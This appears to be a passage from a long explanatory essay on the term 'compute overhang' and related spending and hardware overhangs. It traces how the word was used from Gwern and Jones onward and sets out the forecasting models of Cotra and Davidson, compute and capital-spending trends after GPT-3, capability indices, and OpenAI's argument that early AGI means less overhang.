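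The older sense survived GPT-3. Nine days after Jones's post, hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* defined a hardware overhang as having enough computing power but poor algorithms. He thought it would matter most if AI was expensive to build and cheap to run, and observed that neural networks were like this. This reason for concern was close to Gwern's, although hippke used the older definition. In 2024 devrandom chose the AI Impacts definition because it seemed to match the original use.

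The word gained a new meaning and kept its old one. GPT-3 led more people to think the method was already known, and they used a familiar word for the situation they now saw. This conclusion rests on a few posts, mostly from one online forum, and a systematic count of uses might show a different balance.

People were also asking a different question. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* recalled that Bostrom used the term when discussing what happens after somebody builds AGI. Christiano's account of a slow takeoff starts earlier, while AI systems are still weaker than people. For someone interested in that earlier period, the size of the next training run matters more than the number of copies of a finished AGI.

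### One word, several overhangs

By March 2023, *Taboo "compute overhang"* argued that people should define the term each time or avoid it. Readers immediately offered more definitions in the comments, which supported that advice. One reader listed seven things they used the word for, including the chance that small groups far from the leading labs would make breakthroughs, the chance that researchers had missed easy improvements, how quickly people would make a new AI cheaper to run, the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running, and the likely effect of controls on computing power.

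The consequences of an overhang depend on what is missing. If it is an algorithm that would run on an ordinary computer, small groups could make breakthroughs and controls on large computers would do little. If it is a billion-dollar training run, small groups can't do much and controls might work well. Someone who says only that there is a large overhang could mean either.

Another commenter tried to sort the meanings by time. A "pre-AGI" overhang exists if developers could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before they have scaled up their training runs as far as they quickly could. This might be true because current algorithms need only more scaling, with less effort than a Manhattan Project, or because a few important insights remain undiscovered. The definition so includes both the spending overhang and a version of the hardware overhang.

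A "post-AGI" overhang is the room for improvement once AGI exists. The commenter first called it a gap in computing power. When the post's author asked what the gap was between, the commenter corrected this to a gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design trained with the same amount of computation.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the size of the overhang. If current algorithms would produce AGI with only a moderate increase in spending, AGI is probably close and the pre-AGI overhang is large. By the post-AGI definition, the same commenter thought, an earlier AGI means a smaller overhang. Two people who agree that AGI is coming soon, and on how developers will build it, could therefore disagree about whether its early arrival implies a large overhang or a small one.

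## How sudden a jump does a spending overhang predict?

Whether a spending overhang predicts a sudden jump depends on how many times more a developer could spend than it does now, and on how quickly the developer can turn that money into a trained model. A large overhang that takes ten years to use up would produce rapid growth but no sudden jump.

*Are we in an AI overhang?* claimed in 2020 that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets and that the increase could come quickly. In a comment nine months later, Jones still believed the first claim but now thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months was very unlikely, and saw a substantial chance only of a tenfold one. Tenfold growth in 18 months is about 4.6x a year, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes three years.

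### Slack and the speed of its release

A company's board can approve a budget a hundred times larger in one meeting, but the company then has to buy things that take time to make. Tom Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives several reasons for delay. New researchers may need years before they can contribute at the cutting edge, especially in hardware. Doubling the staff less than doubles the rate of progress, and the supply chain for chips is too complex to expand quickly.

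The quickest way around a chip shortage is to take chips away from other uses. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the full report behind the post, therefore splits the cost of the largest training run into two factors:

**spending on the largest run = world spending on AI compute × share going to that run**

Davidson guesses that the first factor can double about every three years, based on chip companies' revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime. The second can rise faster because the chips already exist. Davidson thought in 2023 that the share could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but expected that by 2030 it would have room to grow only 10- to 100-fold.

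Even this faster route takes years. In Davidson's report, the share triples every year once investors appreciate what AI is worth, so a hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years. But the report also gives a continuously compounded growth rate of 72%, which only doubles the share each year, so the same increase would take 6.4 years. The two rates are inconsistent, and doubling fits the report's totals better.

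Spending that grows fourfold a year takes 3.3 years to increase a hundredfold. Whether that looks sudden depends on how fast hardware and algorithms are improving. At the recent rates of 1.3x a year for price-performance and 3x for algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows 3.9x a year even if spending stays flat. A hundredfold increase in spending therefore equals about 3.4 years of other progress. If a developer spends the money within one budget cycle, it gets those 3.4 years of progress almost at once. If spending grows fourfold a year instead, effective compute rises steeply rather than in a single jump, growing about 16-fold a year until the overhang is used up.

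### From compute to prediction error

By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so for a hundredfold increase

**100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79**

and the loss falls by about 21%. The table compares the two ways of getting there, with algorithms and hardware held fixed.

| Years | Compute, increased in one budget cycle | Loss | Compute, increased fourfold a year | Loss |
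|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 79% | 4 | 93% |
| 2 | 100 | 79% | 16 | 87% |
| 3 | 100 | 79% | 64 | 81% |
| 3.3 | 100 | 79% | 100 | 79% |

A 21% reduction in loss would be a small improvement if it applied equally to every token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so cutting every loss by 21% raises the probability of getting a whole answer right from q to q^0.79. A model that got 10% of some type of answer exactly right would get 16% right after a hundredfold increase in compute.

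Some skills improve much more than that. Brown and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got about 80%. Training the full model took 13 times as much compute, which should lower the average loss by about 12%. If the loss on additions had fallen by the same 12%, a score of 10% would have risen to only 13%. Sums make up a tiny part of the text on the web, so a model can become far better at them with hardly any effect on its average loss.

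*The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests how this could happen. A small network can memorize examples of addition more easily than it can learn a general method, and for a while memorizing works well enough. But no network can memorize every sum in an enormous collection of text. With enough examples and a large enough network, the general method becomes the simpler way to predict them all, and the network may switch to it abruptly. This mechanism is plausible, but Gwern offers it as a conjecture and had not observed it inside GPT-3.

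### Are the abrupt gains real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many cases like addition. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On several tests, models scored no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

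Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp improvement often comes from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. At 90% accuracy per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Accuracy per step may have risen steadily, but a chart of successes shows a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, the models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two strict scoring rules.

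This is a strong argument against treating such gains as unpredictable, but a much weaker one for thinking they don't matter, because a lot of useful work gets no partial credit. An accountant can't use a program that gets only most of the digits right. An employer might find a model useless at 12% and worth paying for at 82%, even if its accuracy per step improved smoothly in between.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, models of the same size split into a group that learned the skill and a group that didn't, and the chance of learning it changed gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough that was partly luck. If the same is true of very large models, whether a spending overhang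 leads to a sudden jump could also depend partly on luck when a company spends its whole budget on a single training run.

Progress measured across many tasks has been smoother. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an older forecast, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and identifies only two breaks in AI trends. Training runs began to grow faster in about 2010, and the length of the tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster around 2024, as developers let models do more computation before answering. Neither break fits the idea that a smooth rise in training compute suddenly produces general ability.

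How sudden progress looks still depends heavily on the measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by a group that forecasts AI progress, compares AI companies' revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so a year of steady progress on the index corresponded to a roughly tenfold increase in revenue. The update also notes that revenue depends on other things, such as how much of their compute companies use to serve customers.

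Using up the slack quickly also makes surprises more likely, because a developer that increases compute a hundredfold in one step has no intermediate models to examine. If it increased compute fourfold a year instead, it would train three models along the way and could watch partial scores on a task improve.

### Where the ramp ends

Spending can drive most of the growth in effective compute for a while, but a budget can't grow faster than the economy forever. How large it can get depends on who is paying.

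| Possible ceiling for one training run | Multiple of GPT-3's $5 million | Time to reach it at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, Jones's near-term figure | 200 | 3.8 years |
| $20 billion, a large technology company's annual research budget in 2020 | 4,000 | 6.0 years |
| $200 billion, about 1% of the US economy | 40,000 | 7.6 years |
| $1 trillion, about 1% of the world economy | 200,000 | 8.8 years |

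If spending grows fourfold a year, a much higher ceiling takes only a little longer to reach. A trillion dollars is 50 times a company's research budget, but developers would reach it less than three years after reaching that budget. People who disagree greatly about the size of a spending overhang can therefore still roughly agree on when it runs out.

When spending reaches its ceiling, effective compute grows only as fast as hardware and algorithms improve. In Davidson's simple model, which leaves out any help from AI itself, effective compute first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold. Once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips, growth drops to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold. Progress then slows even though no scientific problem has become harder.

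By the scaling law, a thousandfold increase would leave the loss about 29% lower than GPT-3's. Jones thought that progress would then either return to its 2010s pace or continue through a second thousandfold increase, paid for by the model's success. Jones doubted that 2020's markets could manage the second increase, and thought it might take companies worth $100 trillion, or governments. In a more extreme version of the second outcome, the model could design better algorithms and chips, and Jones expected a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. Growth then wouldn't fall back when budgets stopped rising, because hardware and algorithms would improve faster.

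Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a US government project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, even allowing for limits on electricity. That is more than 600,000 times the compute used for GPT-3. The estimate assumes that the government pools private companies' chips and spends as large a fraction of national income as it did at the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. It also assumes the necessary investment and political support. In a spending overhang that support is missing, so the estimate helps show how large the overhang is but not how likely anyone is to use it.

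Without a project like that, the ramp might end around 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which revises Davidson's model, argues that training compute can't keep growing at its recent pace much beyond then. To sustain it, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for training, and roughly as much again to serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers continued growth feasible until 2030, and lists investors' confidence, regulation, chips and energy among the most likely reasons for it to stop sooner. Of these, only a loss of confidence would end the growth in spending while plenty of slack remained.

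### How Cotra and Davidson modeled the ramp

Forecasters have built assumptions about spending into formal models. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a report that used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. The report also estimated when somebody could afford that much compute. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would double every two years until 2040. After that, spending on the largest run would stay at 1% of the largest economy's output, growing with that economy at about 3% a year.

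This is a spending overhang that gets used up gradually. Any sudden jump comes mostly in the first five years, when spending rises 200-fold, from $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or about 2.9x a year. After that, spending grows only 1.4x a year, reaching about $180 billion by 2040.

Cotra estimated the later growth in spending from what companies would be willing to pay for a whole project and the share that would go to the final run. Critics thought this growth was too steep. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* objects that $1 billion for a run in 2025 seemed too high, and that Cotra assumed companies would clearly see the reward for building transformative AI, an assumption closer to a best case than a typical one. In 2022 Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

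A 2022 forecasting tournament predicted a very different path for spending. Its superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and their later forecasts implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. Many of them had applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Hadshar reports that by 2023 somebody had already spent more than their figure for 2024. When Hadshar put all the superforecasters' estimates into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and spending growth accounted for more of the gap than any other input compared.

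Davidson replaced the fixed path with a trigger. Investment grows at its recent pace until the world "wakes up" to what AI is worth. In the main scenario, this happens when companies could, within a year, profitably use AI to automate 6% of the thinking tasks in the economy. That automation would be worth about $3 trillion a year. After the wake-up, the largest training run takes a rapidly growing share of the world's chips until that share reaches a limit. Spending then doubles every three years up to about 1% of world output. This path rises faster and further than Cotra's, which had slowed to 3% growth a year at around $200 billion.

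More money also goes into research after the wake-up, but the results come slowly. Davidson estimates that each doubling of all the money ever spent on hardware research has led to about five doublings of price-performance. That total has built up over decades, so it is hard to double. If growth in annual spending on hardware research jumps overnight from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. A surge of investment therefore makes training runs larger long before it makes chips cheaper.

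Davidson uses the model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of thinking tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. If the largest run can still increase its share of the world's chips tenfold, that quickly covers one of the four orders of magnitude, and closing the whole gap takes about eight years without help from AI. If the gap is only a factor of 100, the same increase covers one of the two orders of magnitude, and closing the gap takes two or three years. A spending overhang therefore produces a sudden transition only if the compute gap is small relative to the possible increase in chip share.

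Adding AI's own contribution to research shortens the best guess for the transition to about five years, and the median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions was about three. A transition of less than a year usually required a small gap and a lot of room to increase the share of chips, or AI that had already automated much of AI research. Developers also have more room left to scale up if human-level AI needs less compute. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson puts the probability of a transition of less than a year at about 25%, or about 40% if the typical estimate of the compute required falls from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP.

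The wake-up is the model's weak point. Davidson says that the model relies on "hacky assumptions" instead of representing anyone's incentives to invest. Davidson therefore assumed the surge in spending, and its appearance in the results is no evidence that it will happen. A single threshold at 6% probably also makes the change too abrupt, since Christiano's argument for continuity suggests that some investors would act at 3%, and a few at 1%.

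Later work mostly kept the framework and changed the numbers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, uses the same method as Davidson's. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about the growth of spending and about price-performance, but far too low on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow by about 30% a year and which grew by about 200%. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* uses the faster growth and a higher estimate of how much research AI could already automate, which moves the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030.

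The correction also makes a jump in spending matter less. A hundredfold increase in spending is equivalent to almost nine years of other progress if algorithms and hardware each improve 1.3x a year, but only 3.4 years if algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware still improves 1.3x. The forecasters got the spending roughly right but would have overestimated how far a sudden increase could put one developer ahead of the trend.

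*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds a delay that earlier versions of its forecasting model left out. Developers have to train a new AI model before they can benefit from better algorithms, so the update simulates the leading training run explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. The same delay applies to a bigger budget, because a company that already has the money and chips still has to wait for the run to finish.

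### Would it be safer to spend the money early?

If slack makes progress sudden, developers could smooth later progress by using up the slack while AI is still weak. OpenAI later used a version of this argument. An obvious objection is that spending more now also brings powerful AI sooner.

To compare the two effects, suppose hardware and algorithms together improve 3.9x a year whatever happens, and developers could spend 100 times more than they do. Suppose also that AI starts to have large effects at 10,000 times today's effective compute and reaches human level at a million times.

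| | Large effects begin | Human level | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows fourfold a year from now | Year 3.4 | Year 6.8 | 3.4 years |
| Spending waits for large effects, then grows fourfold a year | Year 6.8 | Year 8.4 | 1.7 years |
| Spending waits for large effects, then rises a hundredfold at once | Year 6.8 | Year 6.8 | Almost none |

Compared with waiting and then spending at the same pace, early spending doubles the time between AI's first large effects and human-level AI, from 1.7 years to 3.4. This would give people longer to learn from systems that are powerful but not yet at human level. However, the first large effects would arrive 3.4 years sooner, and human-level AI 1.7 years sooner. The case for early spending is strongest if the alternative is to wait and then release the spending all at once. Human-level AI would then arrive in the same year either way,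 and waiting would only take away the time to learn from weaker systems.

Davidson found a similar trade-off between a later arrival and a longer transition. With the difficulty of human-level AI held fixed, making the transition two years shorter delayed its end by three years. The differences came from how early AI becomes useful for research, not from when developers spend their money.

The table makes early spending look better than it should because it assumes that hardware and algorithms improve at the same rate in every case. Larger budgets attract researchers and pay for chip factories, and impressive models attract more investors. In Davidson's model, these effects speed up progress in both hardware and algorithms, so early spending would bring human-level AI forward by more than the table shows. The benefit of the extra years in between depends on how people use them. A safety researcher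 who can only learn from advanced systems gains from having them earlier, while a government that needs ten years to pass a law loses time.

Early spending also has to use up most of the slack before it can make progress smoother. If the true ceiling is $1 trillion, a developer that increases its spending a hundredfold from $5 million could still increase it another 2,000-fold. The models would be stronger and the critical period closer, but there would still be more than enough money left for a jump.

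## Did spending and capabilities jump after 2020?

Jones cut the forecast from a hundredfold increase to a possible tenfold one within 18 months because "reality has substantially undershot my fears". A reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* had pointed out that Google had built a model with many times GPT-3's parameters, but that nobody had announced a run with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute.

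Jones still believed in the overhang, but had wrongly assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as Jones did. Jones had dropped everything to work on AI safety and knew of nobody else who had. If a realization triggers the jump, the jump's speed depends on how many people with money have that realization at about the same time.

### How long a hundredfold increase took

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Months after Jones's post |
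|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 70 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 | 40 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Early 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 1,500 | about 55 |

The figure for PaLM is the product of its 540 billion parameters, the 780 billion tokens Google trained it on, and six FLOP per parameter for each token. The other three figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which has high confidence only in the one for Grok 3. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 26 to 140 times GPT-3's compute, so GPT-4 may already have used more than 100 times as much. Gemini Ultra is the first model whose central estimate is above 100 times.

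The hundredfold increase took about three and a half years from GPT-3's release. Companies finish training some months before they release a model, so the decisions came earlier than these dates, but not early enough to make a forecast of months correct. The revised forecast was closer. PaLM was a little under ten times GPT-3 and came out 20 months after the original post, so the forecast narrowly missed on both size and time. PaLM came out 18 months after Jones's later comment, so counting from then, the forecast missed only on size.

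### A trend older than GPT-3

An increase over three and a half years could still break from the previous trend. Epoch AI checked this in 2024 by extrapolating from GPT-3. If the largest model's compute had grown 4x a year, it would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ by the time of Gemini Ultra. At 5x a year, the figures would have been 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The compute for both models falls between the two projections.

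This is less impressive than a real forecast because the growth rates come partly from data that include those models. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI gets growth of 3.2x a year for notable models in general and 6.9x for the ten largest at any time. Extrapolating from June 2020 at those rates gives 26 to 220 times GPT-3's compute by March 2023. That range is wide, but GPT-4 is well inside it, and a forecaster could have predicted it from the earlier trend without the idea of an overhang.

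The same data suggest that the fastest growth came before GPT-3. Among the largest models of all kinds, growth slowed to about 4.2x a year around 2018. Epoch AI isn't confident about the cause, but suggests that AI was in a "compute overhang" from 2010 to 2018. Experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer. The size of the slowdown also depends on how Epoch AI treats DeepMind's AlphaGo programs, which used unusually large amounts of compute.

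Growth in the training compute of language models slowed later, around the middle of 2020. Until then they had been catching up with the largest models in other fields, and afterwards their compute grew about 5x a year, like that of other models. GPT-3 was part of the catching up. It used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI had released seven months earlier. That jump prompted Jones's post, and no jump as large followed in so short a time.

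### The cost of the largest runs

The cost of a training run has grown more slowly than its compute. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) spread the price of the chips over their working life and found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 5.3 years. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, a run would cost about $1 billion in 2026, the sum Jones thought a technology company could plausibly spend at once in 2020.

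The rest of the growth came from getting more computation for each dollar. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in compute to spending and some to better hardware. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the ten largest models, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, and longer training and faster chips account for the rest. Longer training also costs more, so the breakdown is compatible with spending being the larger part.

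As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of language models had grown about 5x a year since 2020 (interval 4x to 6x). But the largest run it knew of was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing 5x a year, it would have been six or seven times higher by September 2026. Companies now publish less about their models, so one may well have set a new record without announcing it. They have also found other uses for their chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is only about three times GPT-4's compute and about a seventh of Grok 3's.

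A company's whole compute budget may therefore be a better guide to recent spending than its largest run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending grew roughly ninetyfold in about three years, or 4x a year, while OpenAI's was growing 3x a year. Much of this money pays for serving customers, but Anthropic's growth is still very close to the steep ramp in which a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years, and far slower than a hundredfold increase in one budget cycle.

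### Why the big money moved in 2023

The large technology companies had the most money to spend in 2020, and for a few years they didn't change course very much.

| Year | Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $94 billion | |
| 2024 | $224 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 83% |
| 2026 (planned) | up to $740 billion | 80% |

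The first two figures come from Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, and the third comes from Tom's Hardware. The last is the sum of the plans Fortune reported in October 2026. The figures may not all count leases the same way, and they include things like Amazon's warehouses, so the growth rates are rough. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses consistent definitions from the companies' filings, adds Oracle, and finds growth of 70% a year since early 2023.

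According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and about 2.5x a year after that. This is the closest thing to a jump in the spending record. It came more than two years after GPT-3, and it affected the world's total stock of AI chips much more than the largest training runs, which kept growing at about their earlier pace.

In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, Gwern reviewed the state of scaling in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and wrote that "the curves have not bent". The review also made predictions for the next two years. A third party evaluated it in October 2024, and Gwern has added notes on which predictions came true.

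Gwern expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary business expense. Spending did rise, but by more than Gwern predicted. Amodei later put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from June 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars. Gwern also expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and now calls this the most important wrong prediction in the review. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity created what Gwern calls a "Sputnik moment". Google's chief executive merged Google Brain with DeepMind and had the new group work on a competitor.

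Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page. If that is right, the event that triggered the big spending needed no new level of compute. This supports the idea that a lack of belief had held spending back, but counts against the idea that GPT-3 would supply that belief. Gwern thinks nobody, inside OpenAI or outside it, could have predicted the moment, because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the overhang in 2020 and still have had no good way to predict when the spending would come.

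Chip supply and general economic growth may also explain part of the timing. Nvidia's H100, a much faster AI chip, went on sale at about the time ChatGPT was released, so some of the 2023 surge would probably have happened anyway.

The review also treats delay as a cause of overhangs. Gwern wasn't very worried that reluctant researchers or a bad economy would delay scaling, because developers could catch up later as long as hardware kept improving. A war over Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, was more worrying because it would interrupt that improvement.

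### The idle money runs low

According to S&P Global (2026), S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital investment in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. This ratio, one measure of companies' idle money, has fallen since, partly because of spending on AI.

Epoch AI found that investment by the five largest spenders grew about 70% a year from early 2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate, grew about 23% a year. At those rates, investment would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that it had begun to do so by the second quarter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had already fallen from about $26 billion a year to $1.2 billion.

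The companies remain very profitable, and they have other ways to raise money. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* mentions that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. But Fortune (2026) reported that by late July, Microsoft's shares had fallen 21% that year and Meta's almost 10%, as investors questioned what the companies were getting for their spending.

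Technology shares did worse in the autumn. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Investors' worries included financing, doubtful returns and the possibility that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, Reuters reported. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Share prices are a poor measure of what companies will do next year, and companies' October spending plans were the highest yet. But share prices affect how cheaply a company can raise money by selling new shares, which matters more once its own cash no longer covers its plans.

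Total spending can't grow another hundredfold, because a hundred times $740 billion is $74 trillion, most of the world's yearly output. Computing power for a single developer or training run has more room to grow, because the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects them to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production. Investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

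### Did capabilities leave their trend?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after that.

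Epoch AI then repeated the fit on random resamples of the data. The speedup came out between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the break between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, so although the acceleration is fairly well established, it may have been gradual.

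Because the two lines have to meet, this method can detect a change of pace but not a sudden jump, which is easier to see in the individual scores. GPT-3.5, listed under March 2022, beat a record less than seven weeks old by 8.7 points. GPT-4 added 7.2 points a year later, and the record rose by less than one point in the following eleven months. The 8.7-point jump equaled about a year of progress at the pace of the time. The uncertainty range for each of the two models is about 18 points wide, so the jumps could be partly noise.

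Nothing in these scores is close to the 3.4-year lead a developer would have gained by increasing spending a hundredfold within one budget cycle. GPT-3, which came too early to be included in the index, may have been a larger break from the trend. It was perhaps one or two years ahead of the previous trend on the Penn Treebank, an older test of text prediction.

A second measure is the length of the tasks a model can do. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-3 managed tasks of about 9 seconds, GPT-4 about 5 minutes and GPT-5 about 2.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours in November 2025, though the confidence interval runs from under 2 hours to about 20. Epoch AI finds that growth in this measure also sped up, by about 40%, in October 2024.

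Both changes of pace came well after the 2023 surge in spending began. Epoch AI notes that they roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, which fits the October date for task lengths better than the April date for the index. In either case, developers changed how they trained and used their models, while the compute of the largest training runs stayed on its earlier trend.

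### What the money bought

METR's results can be set beside the training compute of the same models.

| Step | Time between releases | Increase in training compute | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 7 months | 160-fold | about 4-fold |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | about 70-fold | 36-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | about 3-fold | 26-fold |

The first row is unreliable because GPT-2 could do almost none of the tasks. The estimate for GPT-5's compute is also rough, and the true increase could be anything from nothing to tenfold. Even so, the contrast between the last two rows is too large for these uncertainties to explain. OpenAI used far more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-3 and got a much better model. GPT-5 then improved on GPT-4 by a similar amount with little more training compute, using better methods and more computation for each answer.

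Reasoning explains only part of that. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that doesn't reason at length, scored 136.5 on the index. GPT-4 had scored 125.8 two years earlier with six times as much training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released within a month of that DeepSeek-V3 version, scored 137.2 with about 19 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. DeepSeek had the advantage of being a follower, which can copy methods that others paid to discover and learn from the text their models produce. Its low cost therefore doesn't show that anyone could have reached that level first for so little.

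Over a longer period, scale mattered more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from making them larger and training them with more compute. Growth rates since 2020 imply a similar share. Spending on the largest runs grew 2.4x a year, or 1.3 doublings. Total training compute grew 5x a year, so compute per dollar added another 1.1 doublings, and algorithmic efficiency, which grew 3x a year, added 1.6. Spending therefore accounts for about a third of the roughly four doublings in effective compute each year, and scale as a whole (spending plus compute per dollar) accounts for a little under 60%.

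This division understates the effect of spending. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. The budgets that paid for larger runs also paid for the staff and computing power behind the algorithmic gains, so A would have grown more slowly without the money. It is hard to tell how much more slowly, because no comparable group of researchers worked through these years without it.

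### Who was surprised?

Jones expected more than happened, at least at first, but most other forecasters on record were too conservative. The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated the cost of the largest training runs. Machine learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022 thought AI was still years away from writing an essay for a high school history class, which ChatGPT could do a few months later.

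Professional investors, with far more data, made the same kind of mistake about spending. Its growth seemed sudden mainly to people who had expected it to stop. Wall Street's consensus for AI investment in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web. Epoch AI had projected $770 billion, including Oracle, by simply extrapolating the 70% trend.

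Capabilities are harder to extrapolate, because we can't tell from a steady trend in an index which job a model will be able to do next. In 2022 Gwern allowed for at least one unexpected development and suggested it might come in mathematics, where automated theorem proving looked close to an abrupt change. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. Some of that increase may come from mathematicians changing their habits or becoming more willing to admit to them. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute grew at its yearly rate, it would have risen by about half over the same four months.

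## How have later arguments about pauses and automated research used the word?

Companies raised their AI budgets quickly after 2020, but not in one jump. A pause in AI development might still cause a jump if chips and money piled up while a government kept developers from using them.

### OpenAI's case against delay

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered whether AGI would come soon or late and whether takeoff would be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. An early arrival seemed more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", and a slow takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to learn from experience how to make AI safe.

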